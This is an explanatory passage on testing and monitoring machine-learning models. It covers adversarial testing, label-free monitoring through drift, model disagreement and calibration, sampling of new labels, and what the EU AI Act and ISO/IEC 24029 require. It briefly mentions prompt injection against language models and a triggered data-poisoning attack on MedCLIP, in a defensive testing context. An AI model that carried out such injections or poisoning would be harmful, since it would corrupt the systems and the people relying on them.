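A model needs adversarial testing if anyone gains from its mistakes, as with fraud detection or spam filters. The tester first decides what an attacker could change and what the attacker knows about the model, then searches for changes that make it fail. Since any one search can miss errors, the tester should try several methods and report the share of examples on which at least one made the model fail.

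The changes permitted in a test should suit the data. A limit on Euclidean distance makes sense for pixels but not for words. One study in the review by Balendran and colleagues attacked clinical notes by replacing medical terms, swapping words and deleting adverbs. Attackers can also target language models through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the model processes.

An attacker may also tamper with the training data. Xian and colleagues cite an attack on MedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, in which noise triggered failures. Ordinary noise injection would probably miss such an attack, because random noise is very unlikely to match a specific trigger.

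### Monitoring before the labels arrive

After a model is released, the correct answers needed to check its predictions may arrive months later or not at all. It can take five years, for instance, to learn whether a borrower will repay a five-year loan. Meanwhile, an operator can compare new inputs and predictions with earlier ones, which *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes as the established approach. The operator can also compare feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction.

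A change in the data is not always harmful. If a hospital starts to admit more young patients and the model works better for them, the inputs will look different while the error falls. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticizes methods that look only for shifts, because they raise false alarms in such cases, and instead tracks how much models disagree. When two yes-or-no classifiers give different answers, exactly one is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of new examples, their error rates on those new examples add up to at least 20%, so at least one has an error rate of 10% or more. Agreement is less informative, because both could be making the same mistakes.

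A model's confidence gives another estimate of its accuracy. If its average confidence is 91%, about 91% of its answers should be right, provided that the confidence is well calibrated on the new data. Calibration can be poor on new data, though. When Zech and colleagues moved pneumonia networks between hospitals, the calibration slope, which should be 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4.

*Suitability Filter* (2025) combines several signals of this kind in a statistical test of whether accuracy on unlabelled data has fallen by more than a chosen margin. In experiments with satellite images, it detected drops of more than 3% with 100% accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also tries to estimate how much performance would be regained by fixing each known problem in the data, so that engineers can fix the most harmful one first.

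None of these methods can detect a change in the outcomes alone. If house prices rise but the houses on the market stay the same, neither the unlabelled inputs nor the model's predictions change.

The operator therefore still needs some new labels. With 200 recent cases and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a serious decline. The cases should be a random sample. For example, a bank that learns only whether its approved borrowers repaid can't find out how many good borrowers the model rejected.

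Sometimes the model influences the labels. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert could prompt them to do both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

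### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The threats to guard against, where relevant, include adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The article doesn't mention the train-test gap or noise injection, and it sets no numerical threshold.

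Other articles come closer to the tests described above. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds the provider defined beforehand. Article 10 requires data that take account of the place and setting where people will use the system, and Article 72 requires monitoring after release. Xian and colleagues complain that the Act has too little detail to guide testing in a particular field.

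These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers formal methods, which can prove, for example, that no change within a given bound alters a network's answer. Such a proof is stronger than the result of a noise test, but it applies only to the inputs and bound the tester chose. Neither part sets a general pass mark for robustness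 or treats a small train-test gap as sufficient evidence of it.
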